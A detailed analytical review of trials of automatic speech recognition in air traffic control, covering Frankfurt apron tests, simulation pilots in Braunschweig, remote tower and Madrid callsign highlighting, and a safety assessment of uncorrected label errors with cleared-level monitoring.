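The live results are worse than the offline ones because the software had no access to the controllers' push-to-talk switch and sometimes split a transmission in the wrong place. For the offline figures, the team replayed the recordings with every transmission split correctly. The software began rejoining split transmissions only on the second day. Splitting errors lowered callsign recognition by 3.2 percentage points on the first day and by 1.6 points on the other days.

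Kleinert and colleagues used the offline figures to test the software against its four targets, and it met them all. The live figures would have missed three: a command recognition rate above 90%, callsign recognition above 97% and a callsign error rate below 2%. The offline figures are a reasonable guide to how the software would perform with a push-to-talk signal, which an operational system would have. But the controllers worked with the live output, so their behaviour and opinions have to be interpreted in light of the live error rates. In the roughly 56% of the data with hand-checked annotations, those rates amount to about 570 wrong commands and nearly 1,000 missing ones, although some were greetings and other items that the guidance system ignored.

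Accuracy also depended on the type of instruction. Even offline, the software recognised only 69.6% of the give-way instructions, which controllers phrase in many ways, and got 10.2% of them wrong. For instructions to hold short of a point, it gave a wrong result in only 0.8% of cases but no result in 9.9%. A controller checking the stop symbols on the map would therefore have found few errors, although about one in ten symbols was missing.

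### Dropping the confirmation step

When the project began, there was no approved method for showing that speech recognition based on machine learning was safe enough for air traffic control. The team therefore planned to have controllers approve any command that could endanger an aircraft before it took effect, so that the software's errors would matter less. Because approving commands takes effort, the team did not want to require it for harmless ones, so it needed to find out which commands were critical.

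It used a method called software failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. A group of experts went through the system's functions and asked how each could fail, for example by attaching a command to the wrong one of the controller's own flights. They considered 26 common causes as well as faults specific to the system. They then scored each failure and its cause on three ten-step scales, for the severity of the effects, the probability of the failure and the chance that somebody would detect it in time. The scores yield a risk priority number, which in analyses of this kind is usually their product:

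Risk priority number = S × O × D

S is the failure's severity, O is how often it is likely to occur, and D is how hard it is to detect. If the number is high enough, the team has to find a way to reduce the risk.

No failure at Frankfurt reached that level. This surprised the team, which attributed it to the nature of apron work. Apron controllers do not control the runways, where wrong decisions have the worst consequences and higher speeds leave less time to notice an error. The simulator's guidance system also had no automatic alarms, so a wrong entry could not trigger a false alarm and distract the controller. The team concluded that every plausible command could take effect without confirmation.

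The argument depends partly on the detection score. In an invented example, a wrong taxi route with severity 5, probability 4 and detection score 2 has a risk priority number of 40. If controllers got used to correct routes and stopped checking them, the detection score might rise to 8 and the risk priority number to 160, even though the software had not changed. Kleinert and colleagues did not publish the individual scores, and the trial did not measure how quickly controllers detected errors. The analysis is therefore a judgement by people who knew the apron well, including an assumption about how much controllers check.

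The team listed overconfidence among the risks of automation and addressed it by asking what could happen if errors stayed uncorrected. This approach is sound because the answer does not depend on anyone's vigilance. But the answer was reassuring partly because the system had no alarms, which ATRiCS had left out to match the equipment Fraport's controllers already knew. The new European rules require more alerting functions. With alarms, a wrong taxi route could trigger a warning about an aircraft that was following its clearance correctly. Kleinert and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis of a system with alarms or runways would probably produce different results.

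### One click to undo a handover

The most critical command was the handover, which transfers a flight to another controller's position. If the software recognised a handover that the controller had not given, the flight moved to a colleague's list. The system accepted commands only from the position responsible for a flight, so it would then discard all the first controller's later commands to that aircraft, including correct ones.

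As a remedy, the team added an undo button that appeared after every handover and restored the flight with one click. They also made the handover more visible, because one made by hand barely changed the display. Kleinert and colleagues considered a mistaken handover very easy to detect with this display, but they give no figures for how often one occurred or how long controllers took to reverse it.

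Undo works well for a handover because the flight has an obvious previous state. A taxi route is harder to undo because the aircraft may have moved by the time the controller notices the error, and a single spoken instruction may have changed the route, the clearance and a stop point together. In tests, controllers found it easier to enter the right route over the wrong one, and the final system used this method.

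### Corrections that controllers skipped

The guidance system recorded everything the controllers and simulation pilots entered or selected. In the final trials, controllers made 15.4% as many inputs with speech recognition as without it, and simulation pilots made 40.4% as many.

| Type of input | Controllers, share remaining | Simulation pilots, share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback clearance | 3.5% | 16.0% |
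| Hold short | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Handover | 5.6% | 22.1% |
| Give way | 18.4% | 53.8% |
| Routing | 20.8% | 39.0% |
| All | 15.4% | 40.4% |

Part of the difference comes from the simulation pilots' other work, such as selecting an aircraft to get the information they needed before calling the controller. But Kleinert and colleagues also saw controllers skip corrections, as they had expected from earlier sessions. If the software missed a pushback clearance and the controller did not enter it, the aircraft still pushed back a few seconds later, because the simulation pilot had heard the instruction. The controller's map did not show the pushback, but nothing went wrong. Controllers also left out some entries in the runs without speech recognition, for the same reason.

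The controllers seem to have entered by hand fewer than half of the hold-short instructions that the software missed. The software missed about 10% of these instructions even offline. If the controllers had entered all the missed ones, manual entries should have made up around 10% or more of hold-short inputs, but they made up 4.9%. The comparison is only approximate, because the input counts and the recognition rates don't cover exactly the same data, and a controller may have repeated an instruction until the software recognised it.

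None of this establishes over-reliance. A controller who sees that a stop symbol is missing but leaves it out because the pilot has already read back the instruction has checked the output and decided that the correction isn't worth making. One controller said that if an entry took too long, you left it out, and that this was fine if the pilot carried out the instruction correctly. The input log doesn't show whether a controller made this choice or never noticed the gap. In either case the symbol is missing from the data, which would matter more once a monitoring system used that data to determine when to raise an alarm.

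The simulator also made some errors harder to spot than they would be at a real airport. In two of the three supported runs each day, the software also sent its recognised commands to the simulation pilots' stations, where they took effect automatically. If it misrecognised a parking stand, the controller's map could show the wrong stand and the aircraft could taxi there, so the controller could notice the error only by comparing the map or the aircraft's movement with the clearance they had spoken. A real crew would follow the spoken clearance and visibly depart from the route on the map. One controller noted that the simulator carried out errors directly, which no pilot would do, and thought the resulting situations would be less critical in real life.

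### Checking less as the errors fell

Controllers' complaints faded as the software's errors became rarer. In the early sessions, when it made many more errors and could act on fewer types of command, one controller complained of having to check everything after each call and of being less free to choose when to speak. Controllers expected to see the callsign highlighted and wondered what had gone wrong when it wasn't. Some waited for the result before moving on. In the final trials, nobody suggested that the system reduced safety. Controllers said they could always see whether there was an error and could talk to the next pilot while the result appeared.

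Kleinert and colleagues take this as support for their safety analysis. It is consistent with controllers matching their trust to the system's accuracy, since they have less reason to check every command when fewer are wrong. But controllers whose vigilance was fading would also stop complaining about having to check. They might sincerely say that errors were always visible, because they would not know about the ones they had missed.

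Half of the controllers in the final trials had never used the system before that day. They had no experience of the error-prone version, so their lack of complaints is little evidence of how anyone's checking changed. Each controller also used the software for only about an hour and a half in the final runs, which, as in Vienna, is too short to show whether vigilance fades.

As in Vienna, the team probably had the data to trace how controllers responded to individual errors. This would have shown whether controllers corrected a wrong taxi route more often than a missing stop, and whether they corrected fewer errors late in the day. The team also considered using eye tracking to measure how often controllers looked at the software's output, but chose a colour-naming task because it was much simpler to run.

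Controllers seem to have put little effort into entries that made no difference to the traffic, which fits the evidence better than fading vigilance does. They skipped entries even in the early sessions, when they said they were checking the output closely, and also when working by hand. Trust in the software can't explain the omissions in the manual runs, but it may have contributed to those in the supported runs.

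Speech recognition also affected the clearances controllers gave. When they had to enter routes by mouse, they tended to accept the route the system proposed, since changing it took work. With speech recognition, they could change a route by voice, and they more often gave a shorter route suited to the situation. In this respect, the software made them less dependent on the display.

### Workload, awareness and trust scores

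Controllers rated their workload lower with speech recognition, averaging 8.0 on a 20-point scale against 10.2 without it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Physical demand fell most, from 9.2 to 5.6, and mental demand fell from 12.3 to 10.8. The average leaves out controllers' ratings of their own performance because some of them seemed to have read that scale backwards.

The colour-naming task, the same Stroop test that DLR used for Vienna, gave less even results. With speech recognition, the average number of correct answers rose from 32.8 to 51.1 at the Centre position and from 89.5 to 113.6 at West, but fell from 56.5 to 53.0 at East. Kleinert and colleagues called the gains at Centre and West significant in their 2022 conference paper, but wrote in their 2023 article that, strictly speaking, the gains fell short of the usual standard because there were so few runs.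 The later wording is safer to rely on. As in Vienna, a higher score could also mean that controllers spent less time checking.

Controllers' average score on a situation awareness questionnaire rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a scale of 0 to 6. They felt less at risk of forgetting something important and better able to plan their work. The questionnaire's six statements cover the traffic picture as a whole, not whether the system's data matched the spoken clearances, so a controller who had missed a wrong route would have no reason to give a lower rating.

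Trust averaged 4.6 out of 6 among controllers and 4.5 among simulation pilots. Controllers gave their highest rating, 5.1, to usefulness and rated accuracy at 4.3 and robustness at 4.2, so they evidently knew that the software made mistakes. They filled in this questionnaire only once, at the end of the day, so there are no ratings for manual work to compare with these. They also probably could not separate their trust in speech recognition from their trust in the guidance system, which some of them did not know well. The team aimed to show that trust was above the middle of the scale, but over-trusting controllers would also meet that target.

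### Simulation pilots with a clearance already filled in

A controller in the Frankfurt trial could ignore a missing entry because a simulation pilot moved the aircraft. But if the software missed a taxi instruction and the simulation pilot did not enter it, the aircraft stayed where it was, and if a wrong route went uncorrected, the aircraft followed it. Kleinert and colleagues therefore regard the simulation pilots' inputs as the better measure of how much manual work the software saved, which gives a reduction of 60% rather than the controllers' 85%. They did not publish a count of the errors the simulation pilots left uncorrected.

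DLR did count them in a later series of simulations in Braunschweig, which Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2024) describe in *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. Eighteen controllers guided high-altitude traffic over northern Germany in 107 runs between August 2023 and April 2024. The simulations were mainly for testing a digital assistant for controllers, and in about half the runs most instructions went by data link. The team wanted to know whether two simulation pilots with a few hours of training could manage with speech recognition, because an earlier simulation with heavy traffic had needed four.

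The simulation pilots heard each clearance over the radio and saw the last five calls as text at the bottom of the screen. The software highlighted the flight it had recognised and filled in the matching command on that flight's strip. Unlike in Frankfurt, no command was carried out until the simulation pilot acted. A green button accepted all the commands for the flight, a red one deleted them, and a yellow one opened them for editing. The simulation pilots therefore had to decide on every command, but they could do so with one click and without comparing the value with what they had heard.

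DLR used the speech engine from the Vienna trials without retraining it for the new airspace, so most of the local waypoint names, such as "ekern" and "mobsa", were new to it. Before the team added lists of these names, the engine recognised 18% of instructions to fly directly to a waypoint and got 8% wrong. In April 2024, with the lists added, it still recognised only 41% and got 19% wrong. The simulation pilots therefore received more correct waypoints, but they also had to catch more wrong ones that looked plausible.

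In the April runs, the software made 283 errors in the commands it sent to the simulation pilots, counting wrong, missing and invented commands. The simulation pilots corrected 206 of them and left 77 (27%) uncorrected, equal to 4.5% of all the commands they should have entered. The published rate of uncorrected errors for the 2023 runs was 7%, although 55 uncorrected errors among 1,079 commands is about 5%.

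Helmke and colleagues did not report how long the simulation pilots took to enter or correct a command. They counted a correction only if it came within 30 seconds when the software had suggested something, or within 60 seconds when it had suggested nothing. Some of the 77 may therefore have been corrections made after the limit. But an aircraft can climb or descend a long way in 30 seconds, so it could already be heading for the wrong altitude when a correction came within the limit.

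The most serious of the 77 were 23 missing flight levels. In most of these, the software suggested no flight level and the simulation pilot did not enter one either, despite hearing the clearance. A few omissions were deliberate because the aircraft had already reached the level. In another five cases, the simulation pilot entered a wrong level, such as 290 instead of 390. The team does not state how many of these five came from accepting a wrong suggestion.

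The missing levels look like errors of omission. Simulation pilots used to finding commands already filled in may have taken an empty line to mean there was nothing to enter. But they might have forgotten as many levels without the software. The study had no runs without speech recognition, so it can't show which explanation is right. When the paper came out, DLR was still analysing simulation pilots who worked without speech recognition.

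Helmke and colleagues argue that over-trust was not the cause. In March 2024, a wrong microphone setting raised the word error rate to 21.6%, and the simulation pilots knew that the output was unreliable. Yet 9% of their commands were wrong or missing, compared with 4% in April. This argument is weak because the pilots had far more to fix in March, when the software gave the right command only about half the time, compared with 80% in April. The software's command error rate was slightly lower in March (3.2%) than in April (3.7%), so most of the additional failures were missing commands. The comparison shows that simulation pilots struggle when they have to enter a lot themselves, but it is weak evidence of whether they accept wrong values when the software is usually right.

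The team concluded that two simulation pilots were enough. The pilots completed all 107 runs, but the team considered 4.5% a high rate of uncorrected commands that might strongly affect a simulation's results. It found the 77 uncorrected commands less dramatic because they were spread over 52 runs. However, the controllers spoke few commands in 22 of those runs, so the errors were probably concentrated in the others.

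Some training simulators no longer use simulation pilots. *ASTRA* (2026) presents a system from Singapore's air force that transcribes a trainee controller's speech and generates the pilots' replies. Its word error rate on local aviation speech is 23.45%. Nobody corrects the software's interpretation, so the trainee has to notice any error in it from the reply or the aircraft's movement.

### From simulation pilots to airline pilots

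Simulation pilots are in some ways closer to airline pilots than controllers are, because both kinds of pilot have to check the software's output against someone else's words, heard once. The Braunschweig results suggest that this matters when the words are unfamiliar. Simulation pilots often did not understand the waypoint names and ignored the instruction. Helmke and colleagues estimate that newcomers were lost in about half of these cases with the software and in nearly all without it, though they did not test pilots working without the software.

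The transcript also reduced how often simulation pilots asked controllers to repeat a call. Helmke and colleagues count this as a benefit, even when the software failed to extract the command. It probably is one in a simulation, since each repeat takes up time on the frequency. But a pilot in a cockpit who reads the transcript instead of asking the controller to repeat the call gives up the only reliable check on the transcript.

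The error rates do not carry over to airline crews. A simulation pilot often handles more than six aircraft at once, while an airline crew has two people and one aircraft. The crew also knows its planned route, so an unfamiliar waypoint is less likely to surprise it, and it has much more to lose from flying to the wrong altitude. But real radio reception can be poor, which makes a clearance harder for the crew to hear and for the software to transcribe. A cockpit transcript also does not fill in a command for the crew to accept with one click. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a testbed for detecting conflicts between aircraft, points out that the events in which speech recognition would help most are rare and depend heavily on the circumstances.

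Neither simulation study examined readbacks, although data on them would be useful for cockpits. If a simulation pilot reads a wrong altitude back from the screen, the controller can hear the error and correct it. But if the pilot repeats the altitude correctly from memory and then accepts a different value on the screen, the controller hears a correct readback while the aircraft heads for the wrong altitude. Both teams analysed only the controllers' side of the radio, so it is unknown how often either error happened.

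## Remote tower flight strips and highlighted callsigns

A tower controller has to find a flight on the runway, on the radar or among the flight strips before deciding anything about it. Speech recognition can help by marking a flight as soon as somebody says its callsign. In early 2022, DLR tested this marking together with filled-in flight strips in a simulated remote tower, where controllers watch the airfield on camera screens instead of through a window. One controller ran three airports at once and so had three places to look for each flight. In *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues compare the trial with two others from the same European project.

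### Three airports on one desk

Ten controllers each spent a day in the Braunschweig simulator, five from the Lithuanian provider Oro Navigacija and five from Austro Control. Each airport had its own radar screen, column of strips on a touchscreen, and row of monitors showing the outside view. After an hour of training, the controllers worked one hour with speech recognition and one hour without it, and half of them started with speech recognition. Each hour included 23 flights and three ground vehicles. One run also included a bird strike and the other an emergency landing with a sick passenger, disruptions of a kind that the Vienna scenarios left out.

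The software let controllers record each clearance by speaking it, instead of tapping an icon on the strip with an electronic pen. As soon as the software recognised a callsign, even if the controller was still talking, it inverted the colours of that callsign on the strip for ten seconds. It also turned the icons for the recognised commands dark green. A controller who disagreed could change an icon with the pen. If nobody touched it for ten seconds, the system accepted the entry, as in Vienna, and the icon turned the same light green as a manual entry.

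The outside-view monitors also showed a full transcript of each call and a list of the extracted commands. All the controllers said they looked at this text only out of curiosity.

### How often the live output was wrong

The live output was worse than DLR had expected. The speech engine sometimes overloaded its computer, especially during the first eight days. DLR had also tuned it on only 3.6 hours of Lithuanian controllers' speech from this simulator and 0.9 hours of Austrian controllers' speech. The table gives the rates for the supported runs and the offline rates DLR later got from the recordings.

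| Measure | Lithuanian controllers, live | Austrian controllers, live | All, live | All, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 6.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| Command recognition rate | 88.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 91.8% |
| Command error rate | 5.4% | 7.9% | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Callsigns recognised | 95.2% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Wrong callsigns | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The average controller spoke about 390 commands in the supported hour, so the software got about 25 wrong and missed about 40. Many of these would not go on a strip anyway, because the count includes greetings, wind reports and the name of the tower. Each controller also made about 120 transmissions, so at these rates the software would get a callsign wrong about three times an hour.

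The published results give the number of software errors but not how many of them controllers corrected, how many turned light green uncorrected, or whether correction got worse during the emergencies. The software had more trouble with unusual traffic. Even with word-perfect transcripts, the emergency flight accounted for 7.3% of the problem commands but 3.8% of the traffic. This may be partly because controllers talked to it more than to other flights.

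Controllers seem either to have missed most of the wrong callsigns or not to have minded them. They gave the callsign highlighting 9.7 out of 10 for working well technically. The Austrian controllers rated callsign recognition 1.8 points higher than the Lithuanians did, although the software recognised fewer of the Austrians' callsigns and got more of them wrong. DLR could not explain this. A controller who has just called a flight already knows which one it is, so may pay little attention to the highlight, but the ratings can't confirm that this happened.

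### Less tapping, more checking

In the manual runs, controllers could tap an icon while they spoke. With speech recognition, they had to wait for the result and then check it, which slowed some of them down. Two said that a command the system missed took double the effort, because they had to notice it was missing and then enter it themselves. After the runs with speech recognition, four controllers listed checking the output among the causes of high workload. Unfamiliar airports were a much more common complaint, with 15 mentions across the 20 runs.

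In the debriefings, controllers also mentioned a tendency to over-rely on the software when it worked well. This is closer to an admission than anything in the Vienna or Frankfurt results. The published feedback does not specify how many controllers mentioned it or what they stopped doing.

In one of the other two trials, six Hungarian controllers worked at a simulated Norwegian remote tower built by the technology company Indra, where the system applied recognised commands unless the controller rejected them. The controllers felt that entering clearances by hand had let them check themselves, and that they lost this check when the system entered the clearances for them. They were comparing from memory, because their manual runs had taken place earlier in a different simulator.

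Their point is still a good one. Suppose a controller means to clear a flight to stand 12 but says stand 20. If they enter the clearance by hand, they may select 12, notice that it differs from what they said, and correct the clearance on the radio. Software that works perfectly would put 20 on the strip, so comparing the strip with the spoken words would not reveal the mistake.

Speech recognition also affected how controllers spoke. Three of DLR's ten controllers said they had spoken less carefully in the manual runs, when only the simulation pilots had to understand them, and two said they kept closer to standard phrases with the software. The offline word error rate was 4.4% for the supported runs and 5.7% for the manual ones, which fits what they said. Ohneiser and colleagues suggest that more careful speech could make radio communication safer, and this benefit would not depend on anybody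 checking the strips.

### Card sorting and mixed ratings

DLR measured the controllers' spare capacity by having them sort a pack of 48 cards by rank when traffic allowed, then name the cards the experimenters had removed. They took an average of 364 seconds with speech recognition and 395 without it. Times varied from around three minutes for the Austrians to around nine for the Lithuanians, and after a correction for practice, the difference between working with and without speech recognition could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

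In 2025, Ohneiser and colleagues cited a larger gap from this trial, 289 seconds with the software against 347 without, after removing an outlier. They wrote that speech recognition can reduce workload by 20%; on these figures, controllers needed 20% more time without the software. That estimate is not solid, because it comes from only ten controllers and depends so much on dropping an outlier.

Workload ratings taken during and after the runs gave opposite results. During the runs, controllers rated their workload every five minutes, and the average was slightly lower with the software (2.0 out of 5, compared with 2.1). But after each run, they rated their average workload 0.9 points higher with it on a ten-point scale, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Traffic was light, so the software had little workload to reduce.

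Overall trust was slightly lower with speech recognition, though the difference could be due to chance. On average, controllers rated the supported system as less reliable and accurate than the manual one, but the Lithuanians, who had the better recognition, rated it as more reliable and accurate. This would be expected if trust followed accuracy, but each group had only five controllers, and the Austrians also had to adapt more to the strip display. Most controllers still wanted the technology, and eight of the ten gave it at least 8 out of 10 when asked whether they would accept it at their normal workplace.

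### Finding the flight that is calling

In DLR's remote tower, the system highlighted callsigns based on the controller's own speech. Highlighting could be more useful when a pilot calls first, because the controller then has to find the flight on the screen. Shetty, Helmke and colleagues propose marking the caller as early as possible to shorten this search (*Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition*).

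The software recognised a callsign within a second of somebody saying it. On recordings from London approach, it recognised 93.8% of callsigns with surveillance data and 82.7% without it. For controllers in Icelandic airspace, surveillance data reduced the callsign error rate from 6.2% to 2.8%. These tests used recordings, so they show how quickly a mark could appear but not how much faster a controller would find the flight.

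García, Albarrán and colleagues (2023) tested callsign highlighting in *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position*. Two experienced controllers from Enaire, Spain's air traffic control provider, worked six simulated runs over two days, four of them with highlighting. They controlled two large sectors around Madrid, where calls could come from widely separated entry points. When the software recognised a callsign spoken by a pilot or controller, a white circle flashed around that aircraft on the radar for five seconds.

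The team decided in advance that no highlight was better than a wrong one, because a wrong one could mislead a controller and cause an accident. The software therefore marked a flight only if it had transcribed the complete callsign and found it on the list of flights for the sector. Sometimes it put together a false callsign from other letters and numbers in a call, but the check against the list kept these off the screen, and no wrong highlight appeared in any run.

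The tradeoff was that many highlights were missing. In the simulation, the software recognised 84% of the callsigns that controllers spoke and 67% of those that pilots spoke. On recordings of real traffic from 2019, it recognised 87% for controllers and only 49% for pilots. Pilots tend to speak more slowly and clearly when they call a new sector, so the rate was a little higher, at 58.5%, for first calls and requests.

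The software also missed some airlines' callsigns more often than others. In the real recordings, it recognised all 11 of the Iberia callsigns that pilots spoke, but only 4 of 14 from Emirates and none of 6 from Aegean. The samples are tiny, but García and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: they had trained the software mainly on Spanish controllers. The software was most likely to fail on calls from unfamiliar airlines or in strong accents, where a controller might most want help.

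The circle was also slow to appear when speed mattered most. A pilot calling a new sector normally starts with the callsign, and the circle then appeared about three seconds after the start of the call. In a readback, the callsign comes last, and the circle followed in just under a second, but a controller waiting for a readback has just spoken to that flight and probably knows where it is. The controllers found the timing adequate for callsigns at the end of a call but inadequate for those at the beginning.

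Even so, they preferred highlights on pilots' calls to highlights on their own. Their workload score fell from 9.1 to 7.9 out of 20, and their situation awareness score rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6. García and colleagues take this as confirmation that highlighting reduces workload and improves awareness, but two controllers are too few to establish either. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.020 PJ10-W2-96 ASR TS/IRS for TRL6* (2023), which assessed human performance in this exercise and several related ones, judged the technology ready for its next phase.

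The team had also expected that highlighting the controller's own calls would improve safety by confirming that the controller was addressing the right aircraft. The controllers did not see it as a safety tool, and thought it would be more useful to a colleague taking over the position or a supervisor following a trainee. García and colleagues rejected the hypothesis based on the controllers' opinions. They did not have the controllers say wrong callsigns to see whether the circle alerted them.

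### When the right flight, no flight or the wrong flight lights up

The trials measured how often each outcome occurred, at least for the software. The rates below are only roughly comparable because the systems and the instructions to controllers differed. The Sofia trial, run by the Italian company Leonardo with six Italian controllers, combined wrong and missing callsigns into one figure.

| Setting | Speaker | Right callsign | Wrong callsign | No callsign |
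|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three remote airports, live | Controllers | 94.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Norwegian remote tower | Controllers | 81.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Sofia tower | Controllers | 89.8% | 10.2% with missing | (included) |
| Madrid simulation | Controllers | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| Madrid simulation | Pilots | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Spanish recordings | Controllers | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Spanish recordings | Pilots | 49% | 0% | 51% |

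Helmke and Ohneiser write that highlighting a calling flight reduces the work of searching for it. This is very likely true when the software highlights the right flight, but neither DLR's tower trial nor the Spanish simulation measured how long controllers took to find a calling flight. The tower controllers reported having to search for information slightly less often with the software, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 15%).

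If the system highlights nothing, the controller searches as before. This takes time but includes a check, because the controller has to compare the callsign on each label with the one they heard. Controllers who have come to expect a highlight may wait for it before searching, as some waited for results in the early Frankfurt sessions, and so take longer than they would without the tool.

A wrong highlight can do more harm than no highlight because the controller stops searching after finding the wrong aircraft. Suppose Air Europa 6AB asks to climb out of turbulence, and the software highlights another Air Europa flight 60 miles away. The controller sees that the airspace above the highlighted flight is free and approves 6AB's climb.

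If the controller reads the callsign from the marked label, the clearance goes to the wrong aircraft. Either crew could then expose the mistake over the radio, because one receives a climb it didn't request and the other gets no answer to its request. But if the controller uses the callsign they heard, 6AB climbs after the controller has checked the traffic around a different aircraft. The readback is correct, so listening to it carefully won't reveal the mistake.

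If the software picks the closest callsign on the traffic list, a wrong match may also look convincing, because at a glance the marked label may resemble the one the controller expected. The Spanish system avoided this by requiring a complete match.

The risk is different when the highlight follows the controller's own call. The controller has already given the clearance to the flight they named, so the highlight can't redirect it. But if the software recognises the wrong callsign, it may enter the commands on another flight's strip, which in a three-airport tower could be in another airport's column. A controller watching the right strip would see no change, assume that the software had missed the command and enter it by hand, leaving the wrong entry in place.

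All of these consequences are inferred from how the systems work. The Spanish simulation could not test them because no wrong highlight occurred. Wrong callsigns occurred in DLR's tower trial and the Norwegian one, but the published results don't show where controllers looked afterwards or whether any clearance went to the wrong flight. The Norwegian data would also be hard to interpret because controllers often tested the system with odd pronunciations or deliberately wrong callsigns.

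### How many wrong highlights are acceptable

The two Spanish controllers disagreed with the team's rule and said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the software recognised more callsigns overall. García and colleagues agree that future versions will need to recognise shortened callsigns, at least if the software is also to enter commands. They also agree that somebody should study the trade-off between recognising more callsigns and highlighting wrong ones.

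Accepting looser matches is worthwhile if

added right highlights × cost of a search > added wrong highlights × cost of a wrong highlight

Suppose looser matching raised the share of pilots' calls with a correct highlight from 67% to 90%, but also put a wrong highlight on 2% of calls. For every 100 calls, controllers would be spared 23 searches and get two wrong highlights. The change would be worthwhile if a wrong highlight did less harm on average than about eleven extra searches, which would take roughly a minute at five seconds each. Most wrong highlights would probably do much less harm than that, because the controller would notice and look elsewhere. But a rare one that led to a wrong clearance could outweigh all the time saved, and no trial has measured how often that would happen.

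The controllers' preference is therefore a reasonable judgement about convenience, but it is weaker evidence about safety because they had never experienced a wrong highlight from this system.

Newer software eases the trade-off if developers tune it for the site where it will run. Ohneiser and colleagues (2025) reprocessed recordings from 116 remote tower runs, made between 2017 and 2022 with 40 controllers. A version trained only on Vienna approach data recognised 24.3% of the callsigns and got 34.7% wrong, so it would have highlighted more wrong callsigns than right ones. After training on a wide range of data, it recognised 99.1% and got 0.4% wrong, but this result is probably optimistic because the training data included the test recordings.

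The paper argues that with a callsign error rate below 1%, highlighting "might rarely drag" a controller's attention to the wrong spot. This too is an inference from the error rate, since no controller worked with the improved output. At the pace of DLR's 2022 trial, a 1% rate would still mean about one wrong highlight per controller per hour.

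## What follows when a wrong label entry goes uncorrected

The crew flies the clearance it heard on the radio, so an uncorrected error in a radar label can do harm only through the people and software that use the label later. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023) assessed these effects in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* and concluded that speech recognition does not increase safety risks. DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023) presented the same conclusion to the public. The conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that controllers notice most errors and that monitoring tools catch others, even though some of those tools take their data from the label.

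### Eight hazards

Integra, a Danish consultancy, carried out the assessment in the European project that also ran the Vienna and Madrid trials. Staff from DLR and from CRIDA, a Spanish research centre that helped run the Madrid trial, co-wrote the paper. The team examined four uses of the software step by step: highlighting a flight when its pilot calls, highlighting it when the controller calls, listing the controller's commands in a separate window, and pre-filling labels. They found eight ways these uses could go wrong.

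| Failure | Expected effect | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The output is late | The controller dwells on one flight until the result appears | Switch the software off |
| A pilot calls and no flight lights up | The controller has to search, with slightly more work | Search as without the software |
| The controller calls and no flight lights up | Negligible, because the controller is already attending to the flight | Work as without the software |
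| A pilot calls and the wrong flight lights up | The controller may clear the wrong aircraft | Readback, a colleague's help, no highlight or a different colour at low confidence |
| The controller calls and the wrong flight lights up | Negligible | No highlight or a different colour at low confidence |
| The software misses a command | The controller has to enter it | Manual entry, switch off if it persists |
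| The software shows a wrong command | The controller has to notice and correct it | Manual correction, switch off if it persists |
| The software shows a command for the wrong flight | The controller has to notice and correct it | Rejection and re-entry, monitoring tools |

Most of the failures happen either because the speaker says something unclear or non-standard, or because the software gets clear, standard speech wrong.

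A workshop with three controllers, the system's designers and safety experts gave all eight hazards the mildest of five severity ratings, "No Immediate Effect on Safety". That rating sets no limit on how often a hazard may occur (the next one up allows less than one occurrence per thousand flight hours), so the team based its accuracy targets on what controllers would find acceptable. For controllers' speech, the software had to recognise more than 85% of commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong.

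Some of the ratings look lenient. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues rate a wrong highlight after the controller's own call as negligible, but they warn in their appendix that it could confuse the controller into issuing a wrong clearance. They also acknowledge that a wrong highlight after a pilot's call reinforces the controller's belief that the clearance is going to the right flight, yet they rate this as no worse than current practice, in which controllers sometimes enter a clearance in the wrong label.

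If the software puts a command in the wrong flight's label and the controller misses it, a monitoring tool should detect the mismatch, according to the assessment. The bigger gap is in handling a wrong value in the right flight's label. The listed safeguards are manual correction and switching the software off, and both require the controller to notice the problem.

### Cleared to 120, labelled 100

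Suppose a flight is descending from flight level 160, or roughly 16,000 feet. Another aircraft is crossing at flight level 110, so the controller clears the first flight to 120, which keeps it 1,000 feet above the other. The pilot reads back 120, but the software enters 100 in the label. The controller, already talking to someone else, does not correct it.

Many control centres have a tool that warns when an aircraft is not at its cleared level. *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* (2025), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, explains that the tool compares the level reported by the aircraft's transponder with the cleared level the controller entered. To limit unnecessary warnings, it normally gives none while the aircraft is moving towards the entered level or is within about 200 feet of it. It warns if the aircraft stops at another level for longer than a set time.

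If the crew flies the clearance correctly, the tool gives no warning during the descent but reports a deviation when the flight levels off at 120, 2,000 feet above the entered level.

The warning may lead the controller to check the label and correct it. But a controller who trusts the label more than their memory may think the crew has stopped too early and tell them to continue down to 100. That instruction is a valid new clearance, and it sends the flight through the level of the crossing aircraft. The crew has little reason to question it, because descents often come in several steps.

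Suppose the crew reads back 120 but sets 100 in the autopilot by mistake. With the correct value in the label, the tool would warn the controller when the flight was about 200 feet below 120. That would still leave little time, since SKYbrary notes that a deviation of 300 to 400 feet is often enough to bring two aircraft too close together. With 100 in the label, the flight appears to be descending normally, so the tool gives no warning as it passes 110 or when it levels off at 100.

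The warning can come too late even if the crew's mistake differs from the software's. If the crew set 110, the tool would give no warning during the descent. It would warn only after the flight had stayed at 110 for the preset time, and by then the flight would be at the same level as the crossing aircraft.

False warnings should be far more common than hidden deviations, because a hidden deviation requires both the software and the crew to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one cleared level in 100 is wrong in the label and crews fly one clearance in 1,000 to the wrong level. If the errors are independent, 100,000 clearances would produce about 1,000 wrong entries, and a crew error would coincide with about one of them. The errors may not be fully independent, since a mumbled clearance can mislead both the software and the crew.

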